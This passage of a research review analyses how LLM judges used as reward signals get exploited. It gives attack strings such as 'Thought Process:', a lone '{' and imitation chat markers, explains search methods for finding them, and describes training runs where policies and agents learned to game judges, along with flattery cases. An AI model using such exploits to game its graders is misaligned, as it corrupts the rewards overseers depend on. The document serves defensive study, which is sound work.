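Their program takes 50 problems from a test set. For each one, it gives the judge model the question, followed by the heading "Solution Process (Final Step Only):", and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. A beam search, which extends many candidate strings at once and discards the least probable, starts with the 300 most likely first tokens and narrows to five strings at a length of seven tokens. The program then puts every string kept at any length into the full judging prompt, with the reference answer. A string succeeds on a problem if the judge gives "Yes" a higher score than "No" as its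 next token.

Li, Wu and Liu ran the search on six general-purpose judges and four test sets. When the string was the whole response, the false positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and test set.

That figure counts a problem as a failure if at least one string in the pool gets past the judge, and a pool can hold hundreds of strings (936 for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH). The median FPR for a single string was 30.3%. If successes were independent, seven strings at that rate would get at least one acceptance on about 92% of problems. Counted the same way, the ten master keys averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the test sets and 96.5% on GSM8K. Exposure depends on the rate for each pattern, so the median is more useful for predicting what happens in training.

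Some of the strings found by search are ordinary text. Qwen3-30B accepted "Okay," as a complete response to 85% of MATH problems. Other strings imitate the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat. Of 265 strings found with Llama judges, 130 were short natural fragments such as "##" and 117 imitated chat markers.

The two kinds need different remedies. Li, Wu and Liu discarded every string with an unusual symbol, a speaker label, a verdict word or a heading from the judging prompt. On Omni-Judge, this cut the false positive rate of a separate pool of strings from 30.4% to 1.4%. On Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also caused false positives.

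Li, Wu and Liu's results also conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues on two judges. In their rerun, the ten master keys together succeeded on at most 0.34% of problems with Omni-Judge and 0.02% with General-Verifier, whereas Zhao and colleagues found rates of up to 54.1% and 87.0% for single keys. The test conditions must have differed, because ten keys together cannot succeed less often than the best of them alone. A likely cause is how each team obtained the verdict. Zhao and colleagues used default prompts, under which Omni-Judge writes a report and General-Verifier reasons before deciding, whereas Li, Wu and Liu read the decision from the first token.

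Small variations on a known string can also fool a judge. For example, when Zhao and colleagues tried near-synonyms of the master keys on GPT-4o, it accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K problems, "Solution:" on 36.6% and "The solution" on only 7.6%. A filter that blocks only the exact master keys would therefore miss variants that work almost as well.

Software engineers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, often malformed, to find those it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to RLVR verifiers. Fuzzing can cover far more inputs than a person could write, but Lyu and colleagues point out that it does not measure propensity either.

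### Replacing the response or adding to it

The attack figures above all come from replacement, where the string is the entire response. Li, Wu and Liu also tested appending, where the string follows a wrong solution. With appending, the average FPR was 58.1% on Omni-Judge, 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero on two judges fine-tuned for verification. For the general-purpose judges, the appending test used smaller pools of strings than the replacement test, which may explain part of the drop.

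Li, Wu and Liu consider appending the more realistic setting and replacement a worst case. This seems right for the start of training, when the policy still writes full solutions and an exploit is likely to appear as an extra phrase in one of them. It is wrong for a collapsed policy, such as the one Zhao and colleagues trained, which wrote almost nothing but bare openers. The replacement figures describe that policy's rewards better.

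The script between the policy and the judge also affects whether an attack reaches the judge. Lyu and colleagues' script passes on only the contents of the last box, if there is one. A policy could write a page of wrong algebra and put "{" in the box, and the judge would see a replacement. If the policy added a phrase after the box, the judge would not see it. An audit of a training setup should therefore apply the attack to the policy's raw response and let the script process it as usual.

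Appending a phrase to wrong solutions also helps identify bare exploits that training could reach in stages. If the phrase makes the judge accept more of these solutions, it can become more common during training before the solutions get shorter.

### Would a policy write these strings?

Li, Wu and Liu argue that their strings are ones a policy could plausibly produce, unlike those built by earlier attacks that follow gradients. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a string the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

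perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 100 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 100. Li, Wu and Liu report perplexities between 1 and 100 for their strings, and between 10⁶ and 10⁸ for the gradient-built ones.

By the same formula, the model writes a given string of n tokens with probability perplexity^(−n). For five tokens at a perplexity of 10⁶, this is 10^(−30), so no training run would sample that string. At a perplexity of 10, it is 1 in 100,000, or slightly less than one expected appearance in the 76,800 samples of one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. At 100, it is 1 in 10 billion. So a string can fall within Li, Wu and Liu's range and still be very unlikely to appear in a run, unless training first makes it more common.

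Even these estimates are probably too generous. Li, Wu and Liu calculated perplexity under the judge that produced the strings, but the policy may be a much smaller model from another family, and its prompt differs and lacks the heading that the search used. The search also keeps strings of every length up to seven tokens, whether or not the model would have stopped there.

Li, Wu and Liu's own results show how much the model and prompt matter. They repeated the search on Omni-Judge with its native prompt and found 526 strings that it accepted. Of these, 491 contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. Each of the other 35 fooled the judge on only one problem. The strings included almost none of the imitation chat markers that had fooled Omni-Judge most often. Those markers came from other models, and their low perplexity there did not make them likely under Omni-Judge.

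The most direct evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose untrained policy almost never wrote a response from any of the 14 families, even though "{" and "True" are about as short and simple as text can be. Perplexity can help rule strings out, but estimating how likely a policy is to write them requires sampling from it.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes find an exploit even when its perplexity is high. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained learned to write long stretches of gibberish, though any particular stretch would presumably have had a very high perplexity under the starting model. If a judge accepts many kinds of gibberish, the policy only has to find one of them, and their total probability can be far larger than the probability of any single string. The argument that high perplexity puts an exploit out of reach is therefore strongest for exploits that work only when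 every character is right.

### Attacks on judges of open-ended quality

Attacks on open-ended judges are older and more varied. An attack succeeds if it raises a response's score undeservedly or makes the worse of two responses win. Zhao and colleagues summarize several of these attacks:

- Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that a "null" model, which gives nonsensical output in place of an answer, can score highly on several benchmarks that use LLM judges.
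- Raina and colleagues (2024) found short universal phrases that make a judge more likely to prefer a poor response when they are added to it.
- Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the order of two responses strongly influences which one a judge prefers.
- A different Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two responses, which made judges that reason at length more likely to prefer the second.

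Other attacks plant instructions to the judge inside the response. *JudgeDeceiver* (Shi and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses optimization to write these instructions. Li, Wu and Liu class both this attack and Raina and colleagues' phrases as the work of outside attackers, whose strings a policy would not find by sampling. Strings that fool one type of judge can also fool another. Li, Wu and Liu took strings that had fooled a small yes-or-no judge and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter model that scores responses from 1 to 5. The share of bad responses scoring at least 4 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%.

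A policy cannot use all of these attacks, because it does not control the order in which the two responses appear in the judge's prompt. It could begin its response with "wait, let me think about it", but on this evidence the phrase would help only when that response comes second.

A policy can learn to exploit biases toward length and formatting much more easily than it can find a rare string such as a master key. Its ordinary responses already differ in length and layout, so if a judge prefers longer replies or more headings, training can reinforce those responses from the first step. Each one may gain less reward than a successful master key would, but the policy produces them often from the start.

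## Best-of-n and KL-penalty experiments: how far a policy must move

Best-of-n selection samples n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. It is a useful middle case between attacks on a fixed judge, which involve no policy, and training runs, which change the policy at every step. The judge's preferences shape the output, but the model's weights stay the same and every candidate is a response the model could already produce.

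### What n samples can reach

The judge can select a pattern only if it appears among the n samples. If the starting model writes the pattern with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a probability of 0.0001, roughly the rate at which Lyu and colleagues' untrained policy wrote exploits, that chance is 0.16% with 16 samples and 63% with 10,000.

The usual measure of how far selection moves the output from the starting model is the KL divergence, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To derive it, let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score below the selected one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies a response's probability by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over selected responses. Since the average of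 log u is −1/n,

KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that a pattern with p = 0.0001 appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% |
| 40 | 2.71 | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.8% |

The factor n·u^(n−1) is never greater than n, so best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, while training has no such limit. If training changed only how often a policy wrote one pattern, moving the same 1.84 nats as best-of-16 would be enough to raise that pattern from 0.01% of responses to about 26%. Two methods can therefore move the same distance from the starting model but produce an exploit at very different rates.

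The formula also assumes that no two responses tie, but a yes/no judge produces ties constantly. Suppose such a judge accepts a share q0 of the model's responses to a prompt, and the program picks at random among the accepted ones. With q0 = 0.2 and n = 16, the output is accepted 97% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 1.44 nats. As at the KL optimum, no accepted response can become more than 1/q0 times as likely as before, and wrong answers keep their share of the accepted responses. On any one prompt, the true success rate therefore moves steadily toward the judge's precision, the fraction of accepted responses that are right, as n grows.

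### The rise and fall of the gold score

The classic measurements of best-of-n date from when the usual judge was a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

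The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the starting policy fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

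With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell over a much larger range of KL divergence than with best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A best-of-n experiment may therefore indicate roughly the judge score at which to start distrusting the judge during training, but not the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they saw optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

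*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used as the gold standard. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have worsened it. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

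*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It proposes hedging by tuning the selection strength to stop near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead adds pessimism to the selection step and leaves the reward model unchanged. Both papers concern reward models with numerical scores. With a yes/no judge, the success rate on a single prompt moves in only one direction as n grows, so the rise-and-fall curve is a poor guide to reference-based judges.

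### Selection by language models

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n with LLM judges on open-ended questions in medicine and science. A fixed policy wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 responses to each question. One of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, chose the best, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen response. The chosen responses beat a single ordinary response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points at n = 4 and 17.2 points at n = 40. GPT-OSS-120B's grades showed no sign of falling as n increased.

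This result provides little evidence about rare exploits. A pattern with a probability of 0.0001 per response would appear in 0.4% of sets of 40 responses. Even if the judge chose it every time it appeared, the average score would fall by at most 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. The grader also comes from the same family as one of the judges, so it may share some of that judge's errors.

Milder biases are a more serious possibility, because the gains are scores from another language model, which don't measure whether the selected responses were also longer or more heavily formatted. Best-of-n is well suited to testing for such biases. If lengths and judge scores both follow bell curves, a judge that scored on length alone would select responses about 1.77 standard deviations longer than average at n = 16. With a correlation of only 0.3 between length and score, the shift would still be about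 0.53 standard deviations. A few hundred prompts would be enough to detect it, but a gold check would be needed to determine whether the extra length was useful.

Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, in which the judge repeatedly scores unfinished responses and only the best ones continue. This sometimes lowered scores. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.1 when it answered directly. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it scored 40.5 when the search generated four continuations per step and kept one, and 51.0 when it generated 20 and kept five. A judge that helps when it selects once can therefore lower scores when each selection determines the next set of candidates, possibly because it is worse at rating fragments than complete answers.

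### Measured effects of a KL penalty

Experiments have found little benefit from a KL penalty, although it should make exploits harder to learn. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

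Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with an LLM judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The gold check was GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores had also been used to train the judge. They tried penalty weights β of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and saw similar reward hacking at every weight. They trained without a penalty by default because adding one had not improved performance.

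According to the appendix, policies earned high rewards from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. This may be a slip, since one would expect high rewards at smaller penalty weights. If it is, the stronger penalties limited how much reward the policy gained from the judge but did not prevent the hacking.

Even the largest KL weight, β = 0.1, was fairly weak. In GRPO, a response that scores one standard deviation above another has an advantage one unit higher. At the KL optimum for β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 22,000. At β = 1, the factor would be only 2.7. These estimates are rough because the standard deviation changes during training, but the experiment probably did not test penalties strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point. Penalties that strong would probably also block most useful learning.

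Zhao and colleagues observed the collapse under a small KL penalty. Such a penalty may not prevent collapse because it subtracts little from the exploit's reward. Suppose the starting policy wrote "Thought Process:" once in 10,000 responses. Raising that to 94.26% of responses requires a KL divergence of at least 8.5 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty for this divergence subtracts 0.085 units of reward per response. The judge accepted about 90% of the collapsed policy's output, so the exploit would still yield about 0.8 after the penalty, more than honest work receives on hard problems.

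The KL penalty can limit how much the policy improves when the judge's errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which, without a penalty, these errors merely slow learning. With a penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on the error rates, so longer training may not make up for the errors. This happens because random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, while the penalty for moving toward the right ones stays the same.

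The KL divergence may be more useful as a warning sign, since it surged in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run but not in one that did not collapse.

### Delay, or a different exploit?

A penalty could delay an exploit without changing which one the policy learns, or it could favor one exploit over another. The second effect follows from the theory. Suppose the starting policy writes exploit A once in 1,000 responses and exploit B once in a million, and the judge accepts A on 60% of problems and B on 90%. If the policy cannot tell in advance which problems each will work on, the ratio of A to B at the KL optimum is

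1,000 · e^(−0.3/β).

A and B are equally common at β = 0.3/ln 1,000, or about 0.043. Below that weight the policy ends up writing mostly B, and above it A is more common. A stronger penalty should therefore shift learning toward exploits that the starting policy already writes, such as padding or unsupported claims of correctness, and away from rare strings that the judge accepts more often.

The experiments better support the idea that a KL penalty delays exploits than the idea that it changes which exploit the policy learns. The early-stopping effect that Gao and colleagues found is a form of delay, but they measured it only with scores. Liu and colleagues compared only scores across values of β, so their policies could have learned different exploits at different values without the results showing it. Lyu and colleagues identified the exploits in each run but never used a KL penalty. To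 test the theory, an experiment would have to train the same starting policy against the same judge at several values of β and count each exploit at regular intervals. The runs with stronger penalties would also have to last longer, or a delay could look like prevention.

### What best-of-n can predict about training

With a yes/no judge, a pattern's share of the selected responses is roughly proportional to its exposure. Best-of-n should therefore predict the first exploit about as well as exposure does, if the samples contain that exploit. Best-of-n also needs no list of known exploits, because researchers can inspect the selected responses and find a bias or pattern that nobody thought to craft.

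The number of samples limits what such a test can find. A 95% chance of seeing a pattern with probability 0.0001 at least once requires about 30,000 samples. That is practical for a small model, since one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs draws more than twice as many, but sampling 16 responses to each of 100 prompts gives only 1,600.

Even a large sample cannot show what happens when selection repeats. Suppose a judge always gives the pattern the top score, and after each round of best-of-16 the model learns to reproduce the distribution of selected responses exactly. The pattern's share would rise from 0.01% to 0.16% after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three and 99.9% after four. Four rounds have the same effect on the pattern as a single round of best-of-65,536. Real training updates are much weaker and less exact, but a training run has hundreds of them. The first round has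 to cover enough prompts for the pattern to appear in at least one response. The shared weights can then spread it to other prompts.

Best-of-n also cannot predict which exploit will dominate later, because the competition among exploits changes as the policy does. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit with a starting exposure below 1.5 rewarded responses per step had replaced the first exploit by step 300. Patterns that become likely only after several updates are even harder to predict, since the starting model may never write them in any sample of practical size. Repeating the best-of-n test on checkpoints during training would catch some of them while they are still uncommon. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring the judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

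## Training runs against judges that check a reference answer

The collapse Zhao and colleagues describe was easy to recognize without a gold check because the opening phrases their policy wrote contained no answer. It was also visible in the training log, where responses became far shorter than in a comparable run that did not collapse.

Exploitation can be much harder to notice than this. The run that Huang and colleagues describe looked healthy for hundreds of iterations, and its judge was better by the usual measures than the one it replaced.

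### Symbols and gibberish after 450 iterations

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B as the policy on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Each iteration sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems. The judge reviewed only responses that a rule-based checker had rejected.

Huang and colleagues built the judge from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They had it grade responses to 1,000 problems, kept the gradings that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of these. After fine-tuning, on ordinary responses that the rules had rejected, 73% of its acceptances were right on average, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

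GPT-4o also served as the gold check, grading the policy's responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Around iteration 450 the judge's rewards surged while GPT-4o's scores did not, and toward the end of training GPT-4o's scores fell steeply. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 from training with rules alone and below the 57.3 from training with the judge's original, untuned version.

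The same judge failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the best result was 55.5, against 58.7 with rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, they diverged at about step 200. The policy then scored 35.9 on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 41.4 when trained with rules alone and 36.4 before any training.

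By iteration 450, the policy had written about 3.7 million responses, 48 times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. Batch size also matters. If this policy had written exploits as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' untrained policy did, a batch of 8,192 responses would have contained about 0.9 exploits on average, compared with 0.03 in a batch of 256. A short run with small batches is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to use in a longer run with larger batches.

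Huang and colleagues print two examples of the judge's reasoning. In the first, the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy had answered "{". The judge treated this as "{0.3}", a set containing only 0.3, and marked it equivalent to the reference. In the second, the policy had answered with a long string of random characters. The judge copied out the string, ended its reasoning without comparing it to the reference, and marked the two equivalent. The two exploits may depend on different defects in the same judge.

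### The order of discovery

Both teams wrote their lists of exploits after seeing what their policies had learned, so the lists were bound to match the runs. Six of Zhao and colleagues' ten master keys are openers like those the collapsed policy wrote, or translations of such an opener. Only the other four, which are symbols, go beyond what the team describes seeing in that run.

The order of events also makes the matches with Huang and colleagues' first two families uninformative, but it does not affect the 11 families they added. The team reports that most of the policy's exploits were single symbols or gibberish. Most of the crafted families therefore played little or no part in this run, even though the judge accepted several of them often.

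It is better to compare each team's list with the exploits learned in the other team's run, because the two teams worked at about the same time and neither list came from the other's policy. Zhao and colleagues' list includes other lone symbols but not "{", so it covers that exploit's family but not the exact string. It includes nothing like gibberish. Huang and colleagues' list doesn't include reasoning openers, the exploit that took over Zhao and colleagues' policy. The other team's list therefore covers the family of only one of the three learned exploits, and the exact string of none. Three exploits are too few to support a general rate, but this overlap is much weaker than the agreement within each paper.

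For an independent test, researchers would have to fix the list of hand-crafted exploits and define what counts as a match before the run. One run yields only one or two exploits, so the test would need many runs with different random seeds. The researchers would have to classify every response that the judge wrongly rewarded, including those that match nothing on the list. They should also measure how often the judge accepts each listed pattern before training, to see how highly the learned exploit ranked.

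### Runs in which nobody supplied an attack

Li, Wu and Liu's training experiments come closer to such a test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, against an unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B judge and gave the policy none of the strings their search had found. Both earlier lists already existed, and neither came from this policy or judge.

Li, Wu and Liu ran ten seeds on MATH and ten on GSM8K. Each run used GRPO on 500 problems for 500 steps, with four problems per step and four responses to each, or 8,000 responses. Their gold check was a program that searched for the reference answer anywhere in the response. It is rough because it misses correct answers in unfamiliar notation and accepts wrong solutions that happen to mention the right number. They treat its results only as a guide to direction.

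The paper defines a collapse as 200 or more false positives in a run, which is 2.5% of the responses. By that definition, five of the ten seeds collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. The three collapsed seeds on GSM8K had 236, 275 and 5,629 false positives. In the first two, about 80% of the rewarded responses were still correct, and the policy was writing 34 and 40 words per response at the end. Only the third collapsed in the stricter sense, where one exploit displaces nearly everything else. The five seeds on MATH look more like real collapses, because their responses also shrank to almost no text.

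The 20 runs produced 13,190 false positives, of which 11,594 (88%) were empty responses. Some of the rest resembled the format of a chat. On MATH, 33 responses repeated the word "Assistant" followed by blank lines. On GSM8K, more than 200 contained variations on "You are a helpful assistant", a stock line that also opens the judge's prompt. Others were meaningless repetitions, including one response that consisted mostly of the programming term "AuthProvider" over and over. The judge accepted it as an answer to a problem about divisors whose correct answer was 120.

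The 88% figure needs some care because a single seed accounts for 43% of all the false positives. After a policy collapses, it keeps adding the same false positive to the total until the run ends, so the count depends on how early a run collapsed and how long it continued, as well as how many policies found the exploit.

### Comparing the learned exploits with the search results

Li, Wu and Liu's search never tests an empty response, so it could not have found the most common learned exploit. For this judge, they single out the string "Okay,", which is not among the exploits they describe in the trained policies.

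They see a closer match in the chat-like text, which they assign to the same family as the imitation chat markers from their search. Many of the highest-ranked strings from their Llama judges combine the hidden marker that introduces an assistant's turn with the word "YES". The policies instead wrote ordinary words such as "Assistant" and did not add a verdict. The two kinds of text therefore belong to the same family at most, and the chat-like text accounts for about 2% of the false positives.

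Zhao and colleagues' hand-crafted list does better than the search here because it includes a blank space, which counts as empty under Li, Wu and Liu's definition of an empty response as one with no words. The match is therefore very close, and this time the crafted exploit came first. This is the best evidence in these studies that a policy can rediscover a hand-crafted exploit.

### Did the judge teach the policies to write nothing?

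A policy can also stop writing because its training has broken down, and some of the evidence supports that explanation. In one MATH seed that Li, Wu and Liu describe in detail, the policy wrote coherent mathematics until step 149, then rapidly shortened its responses, and was producing empty ones by step 170. By then it had written only about 2,700 responses, far too few for a rare exploit to turn up and spread gradually unless each update changed the policy a lot.

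That seed had 216 false positives, 200 of them empty responses. The remaining 330 steps produced about 5,300 responses. If nearly all of these were empty, the judge accepted only about 4% of them. Training should not favor empty responses over ordinary attempts if the judge accepts them that rarely, since about 15% of the responses in the MATH runs were correct on average.

GRPO can explain why the policy kept giving empty responses. Once all four responses to a problem are empty, they should all earn the same reward, so the problem contributes nothing to training. A policy that reaches this state for any reason gets no training signal to leave it.

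Twenty runs against a hardened judge, which accepted almost no empty responses, support the same doubt. Three ended with responses averaging under 30 words, compared with six of 20 runs against the unmodified judge. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The judge's errors probably mattered in the GSM8K seed with 5,629 false positives. The judge wrongly rewarded 70% of all responses in that run, a rate high enough for training to strongly reinforce empty responses. In the other seeds, policies reached an output the judge sometimes accepts, but the results don't show that they reached it because the judge accepted it. Recording how often the judge accepted short responses while the policy was shortening its outputs would help to determine whether the judge's acceptance caused the change.

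Li, Wu and Liu also trained a larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, against the same judge on MATH. Three seeds produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the paper's threshold for a collapse. The authors conclude that the larger policy still exploits the judge, but does so less because it solves more problems. The claim that it still exploits the judge is less secure, because some of those false positives may be correct answers that the rough gold check failed to recognize.

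### Judges that test badly but train well, and the reverse

Attack results and training results diverged in two further experiments by Li, Wu and Liu. In the attack tests, at least one searched string fooled Omni-Judge on 99.4% of MATH problems, while none fooled General-Verifier on any. When they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter policy against each judge, General-Verifier failed but Omni-Judge held up.

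Omni-Judge was vulnerable mostly to imitation chat markers, which the policy never wrote. The policy did write empty, garbled and wrong responses, but Omni-Judge rejected them. General-Verifier failed in all five seeds, with about half of the 8,000 responses in each seed counted as false positives. In these runs, the policy's solutions were cut off or contained no answer, but the judge supplied its own answer while writing out its reasoning and then approved the response.

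If the small policy was already leaving solutions unfinished when training began, these false positives come from that existing behavior rather than from an exploit it learned. The attack test missed them either way, probably in part because it checked only General-Verifier's first token, while the failure in training arose in the reasoning that the judge writes before deciding.

Huang and colleagues got much better results with General-Verifier. Using it behind the rule-based checker raised their policy's average from 58.7 to 60.6 after training on Skywork-OR1, and they report no exploitation of it. Their policy was much larger than the one in the setup where General-Verifier failed, and they gave the judge an extracted final answer instead of the whole response. The difference in input may explain the better result, because a judge can try to complete an unfinished solution.

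Huang and colleagues themselves discuss one mismatch between their attack tests and their training runs. In the attack tests, the untuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted 23.6% of lone symbols and 20.8% of random strings, while the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. On these figures, the untuned judge was almost twice as vulnerable to gibberish, but only the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge learned to write it.

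Their explanation, that the policy was too weak to exploit the untuned judge, is plausible if "weak" means that it produced too narrow a range of responses to come across an exploit. But a stronger policy also solves more problems correctly, so it has less to gain from exploiting the judge. This seems to have happened with Li, Wu and Liu's larger policy.

Another explanation is that the untuned judge accepted the exploits less often than the policy's other responses, so GRPO did not reinforce them. In another of Huang and colleagues' runs on DeepScaleR, with a different judge, the average reward was 0.43 at step 50 and 0.56 at step 400. Rewards with the untuned judge were probably similar. Lyu and colleagues found that the untuned judge accepted "{" 13% of the time, well below these averages, and that the fine-tuned judge accepted it 63% of the time, slightly above them. Training would therefore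 tend to suppress "{" with the untuned judge and reinforce it with the fine-tuned one.

Individual problems differ from these averages. On a problem that the policy never solves, even a 13% chance of reward is better than none, so training would still somewhat favor the exploit. The explanation also fits gibberish less well, because the fine-tuned judge accepted only 10.6% of the random strings. The policy must have found kinds of gibberish that worked more often than random strings, or learned to use gibberish mainly on problems it could not solve.

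### Code that overwhelmed the judge

The exploits so far are nearly all short or meaningless, so they are easy to recognize once someone reads the responses. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program. Agents trained against its judge instead learned to put increasingly complex code into their tool calls, until the complexity overwhelmed the judge and it accepted actions it should have rejected.

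Neither hand-crafted list contains a similar exploit. The entries in both are complete answers to reasoning problems, and most are a sentence or less. A string search limited to seven tokens could not have found this exploit either.

Training could still reach this exploit easily. Agents often write code anyway, so the starting policy does not have to produce anything strange. If slightly more complex code confuses the judge slightly more often, each small increase in complexity earns more reward, and training can build up the exploit in stages. To find the exploit before training, a tester would have to make ordinary tool calls steadily longer and more complicated, instead of collecting strings that fool the judge by themselves.

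Complex code and gibberish both fill the judge's prompt with material that is hard to interpret. They may not exploit the same weakness, though, because a better judge could work out what the code means, whereas random characters have no meaning.

The table compares each learned pattern with its nearest counterpart on a list or in a search.

| Run | Learned pattern | Nearest counterpart | Closest match | Which came first |
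| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | "Thought Process:" and similar openers | "Thought process:" (master key) | String | Learned |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned 1.5B judge | "{" | "{" (lone symbols) | String | Learned |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned 1.5B judge | Long gibberish | 1,000 random characters | Family | Learned |
| Li, Wu and Liu, Qwen3-30B | Empty response | Blank space (master key) | Family, possibly string | Crafted |
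| Li, Wu and Liu, Qwen3-30B | Repeated fragments such as "AuthProvider" | 1,000 random characters | Family, loosely | Crafted |
| Li, Wu and Liu, Qwen3-30B | "Assistant" and "You are a helpful assistant" | Imitation chat markers | Family, loosely | Searched |
| Li, Wu and Liu, General-Verifier | Unfinished solutions with no answer (possibly inherited) | Reasoning openers | Weakness, probably | Crafted |
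| Gaia2 | Increasingly complex code in tool calls | None | None established | Learned |

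## Training runs against judges of open-ended quality

Without an answer key, a judge can reward a habit such as padding for a long time before anyone can identify a clearly wrong verdict. Policies learned such habits well before researchers used LLM judges as direct rewards.

### Habits from earlier kinds of feedback

The most familiar of these habits is judges' preference for longer answers, a finding that *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites from Singhal and colleagues (2023). The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that people and the preference models trained on their choices can prefer a convincingly written response to a correct one.

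In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model, instead of people, compare responses for harmlessness. Policies trained for too long became harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance to most replies, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model flattered users. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

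None of these rewards came directly from an LLM judge. RLHF normally uses a learned model that outputs a number, Bai and colleagues trained such a model on a language model's comparisons, and OpenAI's new signal came from users. The three cases show that policies easily learn to exaggerate things they already do, but not what a policy learns when a language model reads and scores each response.

### Judges that copy a stronger judge

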